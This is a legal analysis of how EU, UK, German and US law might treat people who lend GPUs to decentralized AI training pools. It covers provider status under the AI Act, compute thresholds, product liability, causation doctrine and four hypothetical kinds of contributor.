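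Nous Research runs a pool called Psyche through the Solana blockchain, and its *Democratizing AI* calls the network "censorship-resistant". But according to *Covenant-72B*, only approved participants could help train the 40-billion-parameter model on Psyche. Somebody has to approve them, so the label should not be taken too literally. If a blockchain handled admission and scheduling without anyone in charge, though, a court might be able to give orders only to the contributors.

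### One contributor's share

A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For Pluralis-8B, this gives 6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion, or about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. The company measured 3.1 × 10²², about a fifth more. For Covenant-72B, the estimate is 4.8 × 10²³, about a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's revoked executive order.

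| Run | Estimated computation | Contributors | Average share if contributors did all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 30 providers | 3.3% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | At least 70 participants | At most 1.4% |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 330 machines | 0.3% |

The figure for Pluralis-8B is too high because the company did much of the work. Contributors joined after the first 5,000 steps, worked on 20 of the 32 layers, and supplied about three-quarters of the machines for those layers. If all the machines were equally fast, contributors did about 43 per cent of the training, and the average contributor's machine did about 0.13 per cent, or 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With about 60 contributors' machines connected at a time for some five weeks, the average machine took part for around six days.

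An average Covenant participant performed up to 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 200 times as much as an average Pluralis contributor's machine and a quarter of the computation in the whole Pluralis run. Both contributors lent hardware to strangers over the internet, but the Covenant participant ran industrial-scale equipment for rewards and held the finished model.

Averages also understate the share contributed by the people who stayed longest. A Covenant participant whose update the validator accepted in every round would have supplied about 6 per cent of the training. The American test for substantial assistance considers the amount and duration of help, so this participant would be in a much weaker position than someone who lent a gaming graphics card for six days.

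## Laws on AI models and whom they reach, 2024 to 2026

Few of the laws aimed at AI models depend on how much of the training a person did. Most put duties on whoever releases a model, and some on whoever uses it, so they do not cover people who only lend a GPU. The main exception is the British offence of making a model to generate child abuse images, because people who contribute computing power help make the model.

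### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts the duties for general-purpose AI models on their providers. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, a provider develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A contributor helps develop the model but does not release it. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, the rules apply to providers wherever they are based, so a coordinator in California who releases a model in the EU has the same duties as one in Berlin.

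The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the regulator interprets these rules. They do not bind companies or courts, and they cover only the AI Act, not liability law. A person who is not a provider can therefore still lose a lawsuit over the same model.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises the Commission's examples. If one company develops a model for another and the second releases it, the second is the provider. A website that hosts the finished model does not become its provider. If a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts.

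The first example helps contributors most, since even a company that did all the development work is not the provider if somebody else releases the result. The consortium example is less reassuring for members of a pool that never registered a company, because the Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body". A regulator could therefore treat an unregistered pool as the provider and fine it. After the American DAO cases, the obvious candidates to pay the fine would be token holders who vote on the pool's decisions. A contributor without votes could argue that they supplied the consortium and never belonged to it. The law firm Paul Weiss reads the guidelines more simply and describes the coordinator as the provider.

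### The 10²³ and 10²⁵ marks

The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. One RTX 4090 running at full speed would take almost ten years to do that much computing, and 330 would take about 11 days. The threshold is only indicative, so an unusually versatile model can count as general-purpose even if its training took less computing, and a chess program does not count even if its training took more.

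The Commission chose 10²³ operations because developers typically use about that many to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, such a model would have to be trained on about 17 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Pluralis-8B is more than eight times as large but was trained on only half a trillion tokens, so it is below the threshold, while Covenant-72B is well above it. The Commission had proposed a different figure in its public consultation. It changed the figure after concluding that its examples below 10²³ were research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it did not consider typical of what the Act should cover.

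Providers above the threshold must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Paul Weiss explains that the summary must list the largest websites from which the provider collected text and describe how it removed illegal material. Contributors could learn much from the summary, but the provider need not publish it until the model reaches the market, after contributors have finished their work.

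A model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. Its provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. No pool has come close to this threshold, since Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of that computing. A coordinator who planned a run above the threshold would have to estimate its size in advance and notify the Commission within two weeks of foreseeing that it would pass the threshold. The size would be hard to estimate in a permissionless pool, where the coordinator does not know how many machines will join.

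The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Open-source models and later changes

A provider who releases a model as open source does not have to write the technical documentation or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The provider must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and the exemption does not apply if the model poses a systemic risk. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A licence for research only, or one that excludes companies above a certain size, does not qualify.

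To use the exemption, the provider must also not make money from the model. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these signs that a provider does: charging for hosted access, showing advertisements alongside that access, and charging some users for a licence. The list does not include paying contributors in tokens, since that payment comes from the provider. A pool that keeps its model secret and sells access to it, as Pluralis hopes to do, could not use the exemption.

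People who modify someone else's model can also become providers. The Commission normally considers them the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A Covenant participant who kept a copy of the model and trained it further on their own equipment would need to use about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to meet this test, more than 20 times the average participant's share of the original run. The Commission expects few modifications to meet it. A new provider would have to document only the modification, unless the model posed a systemic risk.

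Coordinators can also avoid provider status by clearly excluding the EU when they release a model elsewhere. If a company builds that model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the company becomes the provider. Paul Weiss notes that the guidelines do not specify how a developer should word the exclusion.

### Banned models in Europe and Britain

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which did not change the definition of a provider, the 10²⁵ threshold or the open-source exemption. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation postponed many duties for high-risk systems and added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. The bans concern AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate realistic intimate images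 of identifiable people without their consent.

The United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* addresses abuse images at an earlier stage, by criminalising the making of the tool that generates them.

| Conduct | EU ban on systems that generate abuse images | UK offence on abuse-image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Making or adapting | Not covered in itself | Covered, with no defence of ignorance |
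| Possessing | Not covered | Covered, unless the person did not know and had no cause to suspect what it was |
| Supplying | Covered if the system is meant for such images, or if it could foreseeably produce them and lacks adequate safeguards | Covered, with the same defence as possession |
| Using | Covered if the user's purpose is to create such images, except in private, non-professional use | Not covered, because other British laws already ban creating them |

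EU legislators wrote in the preamble that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. A contributor who only trains a model therefore does not break the ban, whatever the model is for, but national criminal law may still apply.

The ban can still affect a pool with an innocent purpose. A provider breaks it by releasing an image system that people can get to produce such material without significant technical changes, unless it has reasonable safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. In a pool, all three are jobs for the coordinator or releaser. The legislators also accepted that a provider can do less to correct misuse of a system it has released as open source than of one it offers through a website it controls. The fine can reach €35 million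 or 7 per cent of turnover.

### Making a model as a crime

The British offence had not taken effect by August 2026. Ministers decide when each part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* begins, and the first provisions, which started on 29 June, did not include the offence. Parliament wrote matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

Someone who lends a GPU without knowing what the model is for may be guilty, depending on how courts read the phrase "for use for creating" abuse images. Prosecutors could argue that Parliament wrote a defence of ignorance for possession and supply but not for making. Defence lawyers would answer that making needed no such defence, because nobody makes a thing for a use they have never thought of. English judges also presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind unless the statute clearly excludes it, which makes the defence lawyers' reading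 more likely.

Prosecutors could instead charge a contributor with helping the coordinator to make the model. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *R v Jogee* (2016), a helper must intend to assist the crime and know the facts that make it criminal. This requirement would protect an unwitting contributor, but not one who joined a pool that openly advertised its purpose.

The Act's protections for internet services only partly fit contributors. It defines an internet service provider as anyone who provides a service available over the internet, which could include someone who lends a GPU to a pool. A provider may store material for a user if it did not know that the material was or contained an image generator when the user supplied it, and removes it promptly on finding out. A contributor whose machine merely held some of the model's layers might rely on this protection if a court accepted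 that the coordinator was the contributor's "user". But the protection covers only storage, not training.

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, companies, partnerships and unincorporated associations can also commit the offence. If an unincorporated pool made an abuse-image generator, any managers who consented or connived would be guilty too. In a partnership, the same would apply to every partner. The question in the DAO cases of whether token holders are partners could therefore matter in a criminal court, although a partner who knew nothing would not be guilty.

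A British national who makes such a model abroad can be prosecuted at home. In England and Wales, a sentence of at least 12 months also puts the offender on the sex offenders register.

Pools are an unlikely place to make these models. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who take an ordinary model and train it further on abuse images or pictures of a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, found a webpage linking to models that imitated 128 named victims. Such training can run on a single good graphics card, so it is a more realistic risk for someone who rents a card to strangers through a marketplace than for a member of a large training pool.

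The Act also makes it a crime to maintain an abuse website, write code for it or control access to it with intent to facilitate child sexual abuse. The Home Office says that a service provider who neither knows nor intends that people use its service for abuse is not criminally responsible.

### Defective models and the revised Product Liability Directive

An injured person in the EU can seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, but not under the AI Act. The revised directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, including the first versions of Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B.

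Claimants need not prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A court can presume some of this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. Someone injured by a chatbot's medical advice could claim, but an author whose books were in the training data could not, nor could a company that lost money to a fraud.

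The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A hobby project that publishes its weights should qualify for this exemption. A startup that gives its model away to attract customers or raise the price of a token would have more trouble qualifying. If a company later builds the hobbyists' model into a product and sells it, someone harmed by the product can sue the company under the directive, but not the hobbyists.

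Makers of components are liable alongside the manufacturer if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. Contributors of computing power probably do not count as component makers, although a claimant could argue that they do because the definition of a component is wide. It covers any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected to it, and the directive lists electricity as a product. But training uses up computing power as a factory uses up electricity, and none of it is in the finished model.

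A claimant would do better to argue that the component is the altered parameters the contributor produced, which do end up in the model. But the contributor's program did the sums correctly on the data it received, so it is hard to say that the component was defective. A component maker also has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions, and in a pool both come from the coordinator. The defence would not help a contributor who deliberately sent corrupted updates to plant a fault in the model.

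The directive also treats a "related service" as a component, meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. Computing power contributed to training does not fit this definition, because the finished model still works after every contributor has switched off. Volunteers' computing comes much closer to a related service if a chatbot needs their machines to calculate its replies. A volunteer who was liable might then have to pay for the whole loss, because everyone liable for the same damage is jointly and severally liable.

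In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Negligence claims against a contributor therefore depend on each EU country's law.

### Developers under American statutes and bills

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. It applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers must publish safety information about new models and report serious incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, and the statute gives people harmed by a model no right to sue.

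In a future pool of that size, the coordinator would fit the definition of a person who "trained" the model much better than a contributor would. The definition concerns a person who used, or intended to use, that amount of computing power. A contributor uses only a fraction of it, while the coordinator starts the run and intends the total.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have been worse for contributors, because it defined "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. A whole pool could have counted as one developer under that wording, and the bill had no rule for dividing the duties among its members.

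Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's statute. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and, like California's, concentrates on developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing. An individual contributor is far too small to meet either test. A coordinator whose contributors supply computing for free might also fall outside both, since it could train a very large model without spending or earning much.

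Federal bills would go further, because they concern compensation. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people sue AI developers under product liability rules. It describes developers as those who design, code, substantially modify or otherwise produce an AI system. A claimant would use the phrase "otherwise produce" against a contributor. The contributor could reply that the bill is about design defects, inadequate warnings and broken promises to customers, and that contributors design nothing and have no customers to warn.

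Senator Cynthia Lummis's June 2025 RISE Act would instead protect developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish detailed information about their models. Only a coordinator could meet that condition, and it is unclear whether its contributors would also be protected. Neither bill seems to have become law.

### How far should model makers' liability extend?

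Most American claims against model makers therefore rest on ordinary tort law, the rules on civil wrongs. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concludes that developers who neglect good safety practices already risk substantial liability, but that it is uncertain how courts would treat many of the main questions.

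Scholars who want more liability disagree about its form. Bryan Choi, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), favours negligence because it focuses on the conduct of the people who build and manage AI systems. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that negligence is too weak. A victim must usually identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe. A developer could therefore take every known precaution, still impose a serious risk on the public, and owe nothing. Weil proposes that courts treat the training and release of the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, so that developers are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

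The choice between negligence and strict liability matters a great deal for contributors. Negligence depends on the precautions a person could reasonably have taken. Contributors cannot test the model, filter its data or train it to refuse requests, so they could be negligent only by joining a suspicious run or staying in it. Under strict liability, having taken reasonable care would be no defence, and a crucial question would be whether lending one machine counts as carrying on the dangerous activity. Weil's reasoning suggests that it should not, because the purpose of making developers pay is to give them a reason to reduce the danger, and a contributor can do little to reduce it except leave.

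The harder dispute about negligence concerns deliberate misuse. Supporters of wider liability argue that a developer who can foresee a crime and easily prevent it should have a duty to do so, as should a person who leaves a loaded gun on a park bench. Opponents reply that a duty to everyone whom any user might harm has no obvious limit and would discourage people from publishing models. Outside AI, American courts have often taken the second view. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty of care to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, because the link between the makers and the shootings was too remote. A contributor of computing power is even more remote from the victim, because the coordinator, the releaser and the user all come between them.

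In the best-known case against a supplier to a model maker, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She alleged that Google had contributed technology to the service, supplied it with cloud computing and known of the dangers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her pursue claims against Google as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a final ruling on whether Google was liable.

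*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is a warning for companies that supply computing power to a model maker whose business they know well. Google had licensed the company's technology and employed its founders before and after they ran the company. Someone who lends a GPU to strangers has no such relationship, and would resemble Google only by helping design the model or learning, from inside the project, that the model was hurting people.

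Writers on criminal law are more cautious about widening liability. Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend, in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), consider self-driving cars, whose makers know that some will eventually injure somebody. They argue that if this general foresight were enough for criminal negligence, nobody could build one without risking prosecution, so they would punish makers and operators only for failing to take reasonable measures against the risks. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), reject punishing the AI itself and suggest modest changes to the law, including making a designated person responsible for an AI system. A computing pool could name its coordinator as that person when it starts, which would give prosecutors someone to pursue other than the contributors.

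## How the law would treat four kinds of GPU contributor

Suppose somebody uses an AI model to cheat people out of $10 million and then disappears. A training pool made the model, and the victims look for the people whose GPUs trained it. What those people owe, if anything, depends on how they took part:

- The hobbyist joined a general-purpose run whose coordinator had published its dataset and aims.
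- The insider learned during the run that the coordinator was building the model for fraud, and left the GPU running.
- The supplier earned an hourly fee for processing a few layers of an anonymous job and knew nothing of its purpose.
- The member voted on the pool's decisions and received a share of its income.

The answers are predictions, since no court seems to have decided such a case.

### Would somebody else have done it?

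All four could argue in their defence that another machine would have taken over within minutes if they had left. Avraham and colleagues call a contributor's machine "freely replaceable", because a new one can load the same layers and carry on. According to *Covenant-72B*, Covenant's organisers kept slightly more participants active than they needed so that a substitute was always available.

American courts often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005, finalized in 2010), a summary of the common law by judges, lawyers and professors. Under its section 26, conduct causes harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. By this "but-for" test, a replaceable contributor seems clearly not to have caused the harm. The victims could reply that every update alters the parameters, so that exact model would never have existed without the contributor.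 But a court would ask whether the fraud would still have happened, and it probably would have.

Section 27 makes an exception for harm with more than one sufficient cause. If two campers each fail to put out a fire, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone, both campers are causes. Sebok (2024), a law professor, explains that the section also covers a wrongful cause that coincides with an innocent one, so the insider could not escape liability by pointing out that the other contributors were blameless.

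One GPU could not have trained the model alone, but the exception also covers sets of causes. If three people lean on a parked car and it goes over a cliff, all three are causes, even if any two of them would have been enough. But there is a limit on which contributions count. In a 2009 case about radiation from a uranium mill, the claimants argued that radiation had been a "substantial factor" in their illnesses. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they had to show either but-for causation or that the radiation was a necessary part of a set of causes that would probably have made them ill.

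In the car example, the third person is already pushing when the car goes over. A pool stops once it has processed the planned amount of text, so its spare effort comes from a replacement who is still waiting in the queue. A contributor could therefore fall outside both sections. The but-for test fails because the replacement would have done the same work, but the replacement is not an actual cause of the harm.

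The US Supreme Court discussed a test that would close this gap in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). Doyle Paroline had possessed two images of a girl's abuse that thousands of other people also possessed, and the court had to decide what he owed her. It quoted a leading treatise that treats each member of a group as a cause if the group's combined conduct was necessary for the harm and the but-for test would excuse every member. Covenant's participants probably meet this test, because the model would not exist without them. Pluralis's contributors might not, because the company's own machines could in principle have finished the run slowly.

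Small contributors have another defence in section 36 of the Restatement, which excuses a careless person whose act was only a trivial part of a set of acts sufficient to cause the harm. It does not excuse intentional wrongdoing, or anyone whose part was indispensable. A contribution of 0.3 per cent looks trivial, but if a court excused all 330 contributors for that reason, the victims would recover nothing from any of them. The Restatement's reporters called a similar conclusion about two dozen small contributions "obviously untenable". A court might still excuse the contributors to a pool because the coordinator's part was so much larger.

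It is unclear how far these sections would apply. They concern physical harm, so a court could apply them to fraud or copyright only by analogy. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health law centre at Harvard, described the multiple-causes theory as seldom used and reported calls to drop it. Garmisa (2021) reports that Massachusetts's highest court prefers the but-for test in most cases, even those with several alleged causes.

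Under German law, the victim of a jointly committed wrong need not prove what each participant's part caused. Section 830 of the Civil Code (BGB, in English on LawEuro) makes everyone who takes part responsible for the damage and treats accessories as joint wrongdoers. But people who are careless independently do not commit a joint wrong, even if they act close together in time and place, according to a German ruling that the University of Texas School of Law has translated. Two contributors would therefore not be joint wrongdoers merely because each neglected to ask about the data.

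Section 830 also covers people who all acted dangerously when nobody can tell who did the damage, as when two hunters fire at once and one pellet hits a walker. German courts apply this only if each person could have caused the whole damage, which someone contributing one GPU could not have done. Section 28 of the American Restatement similarly shifts the burden of proof to the defendants, but the claimant must sue everyone involved and prove that each acted wrongfully. In a pool, that would mean finding every contributor, including those who gave only an account name.

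Being replaceable is therefore a good answer to a claim of negligence but a poor one to a claim of aiding or joint wrongdoing. For example, a burglar's lookout is an accomplice even if the gang had another lookout available.

### Does any safe harbour cover training?

Safe harbours protect people who handle other people's material, but a machine that trains a model produces new material. It takes in text or numbers, adjusts the model's parameters and sends out the adjustments.

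The best argument for protection is that the coordinator is like a customer and the contributor is like a tiny hosting company. Hosts also run their customers' programs, and the preamble to the EU's Digital Services Act gives cloud computing as an example of hosting. American courts have let YouTube keep its protection even though its software converts uploaded videos into other formats. On this view, the coordinator supplied the program, the data and the starting parameters, and the contributor's machine only combined them. The argument is strongest for a pool like Agora, where a contributor mainly stores layers for the coordinator.

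An American court would probably reject this argument. YouTube converts a video so that people can watch the same video, while training turns text into something that serves a different purpose. The law student Stauber (2024), in *So, You Want to Train Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) on Your Supercomputer?*, doubted that even a large machine's owner would have a "system or network" under the American statute. Few home contributors would have registered an agent for complaints or adopted a policy on repeat infringers, so most would fail the statute's conditions anyway.

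The hosting argument has a better chance in Europe. It would help the supplier more than the hobbyist there, because the exemption covers services normally provided for payment. It would not help the insider, who knows of the illegal activity.

The argument is weakest in reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues explain that contributors can generate a model's attempts at solving tasks and send back only the attempts and their scores. A single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run a 671-billion-parameter model for this purpose. The pool then trains on text generated on the contributor's machine, so nobody else supplied it.

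Section 230 is the American law that protects against liability for other people's speech. In deciding whether it applies, some courts ask whether the defendant materially contributed to whatever made the content unlawful. A hobbyist whose machine processed all text the same way could argue that it contributed nothing to a chatbot's false statement about a particular person. That is a reasonable defense to a defamation claim, but it fails for anyone who chose the data or wanted the chatbot to make false statements.

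### Likely outcomes

| Route | Hobbyist | Insider | Supplier | Member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Unlikely, unless the machine copies protected data | Possible where making the tool is itself a crime | Unlikely, with the same exception | Possible if the member helped to choose the data |
| Joint | No | Likely in Germany, arguable in the US | No | Likely if the vote knowingly approved the wrong |
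| Aiding | No | Likely in Germany; an American prosecutor must prove purpose | Only if the supplier ignored strong warning signs | Depends on what the member knew |
| Negligence | Unlikely | Seldom needed | Unlikely | Possible, because members can control precautions |
| Partnership | No | No | No | A serious risk in both countries |

### The hobbyist

The hobbyist agreed with others to train a model but not to commit fraud, so the reasoning of *Konferenz der Tiere* does not make them a joint wrongdoer. A claim of aiding fails in both countries because the hobbyist did not know of the fraud, which began after the training had ended. Just Security's contrast between Backpage and FedEx also favours the hobbyist, because a general-purpose model is useful to millions of honest people.

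The victims' better argument is that anyone could foresee misuse of a capable model that nobody can recall. In the United States they would have to show that the hobbyist owed them a duty of care. The Restatement also limits liability to the kind of harm that made the conduct careless. In its example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, because his conduct was careless only in risking that she might shoot someone. A hobbyist who carelessly failed to ask about copyright in the dataset would likewise not be liable for a fraud committed with the model.

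In Germany a claim for carelessness would fail even earlier. Section 823 of the BGB protects interests such as life, health and property, but not money lost to a fraudster. The victims would instead have to show that the hobbyist broke a law meant to protect them, or harmed them intentionally. If the model had contributed to a physical injury, the section would cover that kind of harm, but the victims would still face the problems of duty and causation.

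The hobbyist most resembles the operator of a middle relay in the Tor network, except that the hobbyist's work remains in the model. The hobbyist therefore lacks the relay operator's statutory protection, but lacking it does not by itself make the contribution unlawful.

### The insider

Suppose the coordinator writes in the pool's chat room that the model will produce messages for investment scams. The insider reads this and leaves the GPU running. The insider's contribution before the message remains innocent, but everything contributed afterwards is help given with knowledge. CyberBunker's leader learned of the cannabis market too late for his earlier help to count, but the insider learns of the fraud before it begins. An anonymous rumour in the same chat room would be much weaker evidence than the coordinator's statement.

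German courts do not normally treat everyday services as criminal help. But a person who helps someone while knowing that their only aim is to commit a crime is an accomplice. The insider fits this description and would owe the victims the whole loss under section 830. Germany also punishes people who prepare computer fraud or hacking by making programs for the purpose, so prosecutors might be able to act before there is a victim. A court would first have to decide whether a trained model is a computer program.

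An American conviction for aiding would be harder to obtain, because the helper must want the crime to succeed. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a person intends the whole crime if they join in it knowing in advance what it involves, when they could still have walked away. The insider could have walked away by closing a program. But the Court expressly did not decide whether the same is true of a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use it.

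The insider's lawyers would compare their client to the shopkeeper, and prosecutors would answer that the insider, unlike the shopkeeper, took part in the crime itself for three weeks. The prosecutors' argument seems better if the training run has no lawful purpose, but the insider's position improves if the coordinator also plans to sell an ordinary chatbot.

Civil liability is more likely than a conviction. Under *Taamneh*, strong evidence of knowledge can make up for modest assistance, and the insider knew exactly what the project was for. If the coordinator abandoned the model before anyone used it, there would be no fraud to aid. Prosecutors could still charge conspiracy, but that requires an agreement, and saying nothing while leaving a machine running is weak evidence of one.

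The closest precedent for the insider is the BitTorrent seeder who knowingly shares a film. The seeder's wrong is complete once the film is uploaded, but the insider's usually depends on what somebody does later.

### The supplier

In a pipeline like Agora's, a supplier whose machine holds four middle layers sees only numbers arriving and leaving, and can honestly say that they did not know what the model was for. That claim would be less believable from someone whose machine held the whole model and the training text.

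In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so merely failing to ask is not enough. A customer's anonymity does not make a crime highly probable, because companies often keep their projects secret. Payment far above the market rate, or an instruction to wipe the logs every night, would be more suspicious. The test in German law is whether the supplier accepted that a crime of a recognisable type might happen, which is easier to prove.

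The victims could argue that this lets people profit from ignorance. In *Halberstam* the court inferred that the burglar's partner knew she was helping a criminal business from her odd arrangements with him. A judge could draw a similar inference about a supplier who worked only for untraceable customers at double the usual rate.

An hourly fee does not make a GPU supplier a partner or make vicarious liability likely. Stauber thinks the owner of a supercomputer may be vicariously liable for a developer's copyright infringement, because the owner negotiates a contract that allows supervision and earns money from the project. A supplier who charges a standard hourly rate has no power to supervise and earns the same whatever data the developer uses. Payment carries a separate risk in Germany, where a person who recklessly fails to see that money came from a crime can be guilty of money laundering.

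The supplier is most like a cloud provider or the owner of a card on a rental marketplace. But those businesses have an account for each customer and can tell police whom they served. The supplier can't name anyone, so investigators may have nobody else to pursue. After a specific warning from the police, the supplier would no longer be ignorant, and someone who carried on would be in the insider's position.

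### The member

A member of a pool can owe money without having known of any wrongdoing, because the American DAO cases suggest that voting and sharing income can make a person a partner. But the pool is not automatically liable for a stranger's fraud. The victims must first show that the pool itself did something wrong, such as releasing a model without precautions that any careful developer would have taken.

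If they can, each member is liable for the whole debt, including members who voted against the release. In most American states, including California, a creditor must normally try to collect from the partnership before pursuing a partner's own savings, but this rule does little to protect members if the pool's treasury is empty.

German partnership law may make more contributors liable than American law, which requires a partnership to be a business for profit. A German civil-law partnership needs only an agreement, which can be tacit, to pursue a common purpose. Partners are personally liable for its debts, jointly and severally. New partners are also liable for debts from before they joined, which California's statute rules out. A large pool with changing membership might look more like an association, whose members are usually less exposed to liability, but German law applies the partnership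 rules to an unregistered association that runs a business. Those rules would probably apply to a pool that sells access to its model.

Voting also strengthens the other claims. Members can demand tests, reject a dataset or delay a release, so a court could expect them to take precautions that a hobbyist cannot. If they vote to train on a library of pirated books, the record of the vote shows what they knew and that they acted together.

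A member's best defence is that one vote in several hundred is not a real share in management and that the income is really a wage. The dismissal of the passive investor in *Samuels* supports this defence, but *Sarcuni* does not. The DAO token holder is the obvious precedent, but the member also does part of the work, which makes a partnership more likely.

### From $30,000 to $10 million

If 330 contributors each did an equal share of the training, each share would be 0.3 per cent, or $30,000 of the $10 million loss. Pluralis's own machines also did some of the work, so the average contributor's machine in that run supplied about 0.13 per cent, which would come to $13,000. These sums assume that a court finds the contributor liable and divides the loss by computing power, and it might do neither.

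| How a court might divide the loss | What one contributor would owe |
|---|---|
| By share of computing, at 0.3 per cent | $30,000 |
| By share of fault, with 5 per cent for all 330 contributors together | About $1,500 |
| Joint and several liability, with ten contributors who can pay and share equally | $10 million at first, $1 million after recovering from the others |
| Joint and several liability, with nobody else to recover from | $10 million |

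In Germany, section 421 of the BGB governs joint and several liability (LawEuro, *Division 7. More than one obligor and obligee*). The person who pays can claim from the others, and the share of anyone who cannot pay is spread among the rest. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability for careless defendants but kept it for people who commit a deliberate wrong together. Sebok's *Damages* reports that where two wrongful causes would each have done the harm on its own, a newer part of the Restatement makes both parties liable for all or part of it.

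Contributors would want to divide the loss by computing power, since the coordinator's logs make that easy. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, quotes the older American rule that a court may divide a single harm if there is a reasonable basis for working out how much each cause contributed. The victims would reply that the logs measure each person's share of the training, not of the fraud, so doing 0.3 per cent of the computation does not mean causing 0.3 per cent of the harm. A jury dividing the loss by fault would probably assign most of it to the fraudster and the coordinator, and more to the insider than to someone who did the same work unknowingly.

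*Paroline* offers a compromise. The victim sought all her losses, which ran to millions of dollars, from one of thousands of offenders. The Supreme Court refused to make him pay the full sum, but it also refused to let him pay nothing or a token amount. He owed an amount that reflected his relative role, and judges could consider the likely number of offenders and whether he had distributed the images or helped to produce them. In 2018 Congress set a minimum of $3,000 for each defendant. In such cases, *Liability for Mass Sexual Abuse* criticises courts for applying causation tests that fail when many people's acts are together more than enough to cause the harm.

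The decision concerned payments that a criminal court orders under one statute, so it does not bind a judge in an ordinary lawsuit. The justices also stressed that Paroline had no contact with most of the other offenders, and distinguished him from a member of a gang that beats someone up. Contributors who do not know about a wrong could use that distinction, but it works against the insider, who knew the shared purpose and whose machine exchanged results with the others every few minutes.

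### Illegal material on the contributor's own disk

A contributor can also commit a wrong by storing certain data, whatever anyone later does with the model. Covenant's participants downloaded portions of the dataset in advance, and the software downloaded new portions in the background as training used up the old ones. Their disks therefore always held text that they had probably never looked at, whereas Agora sent its contributors no text.

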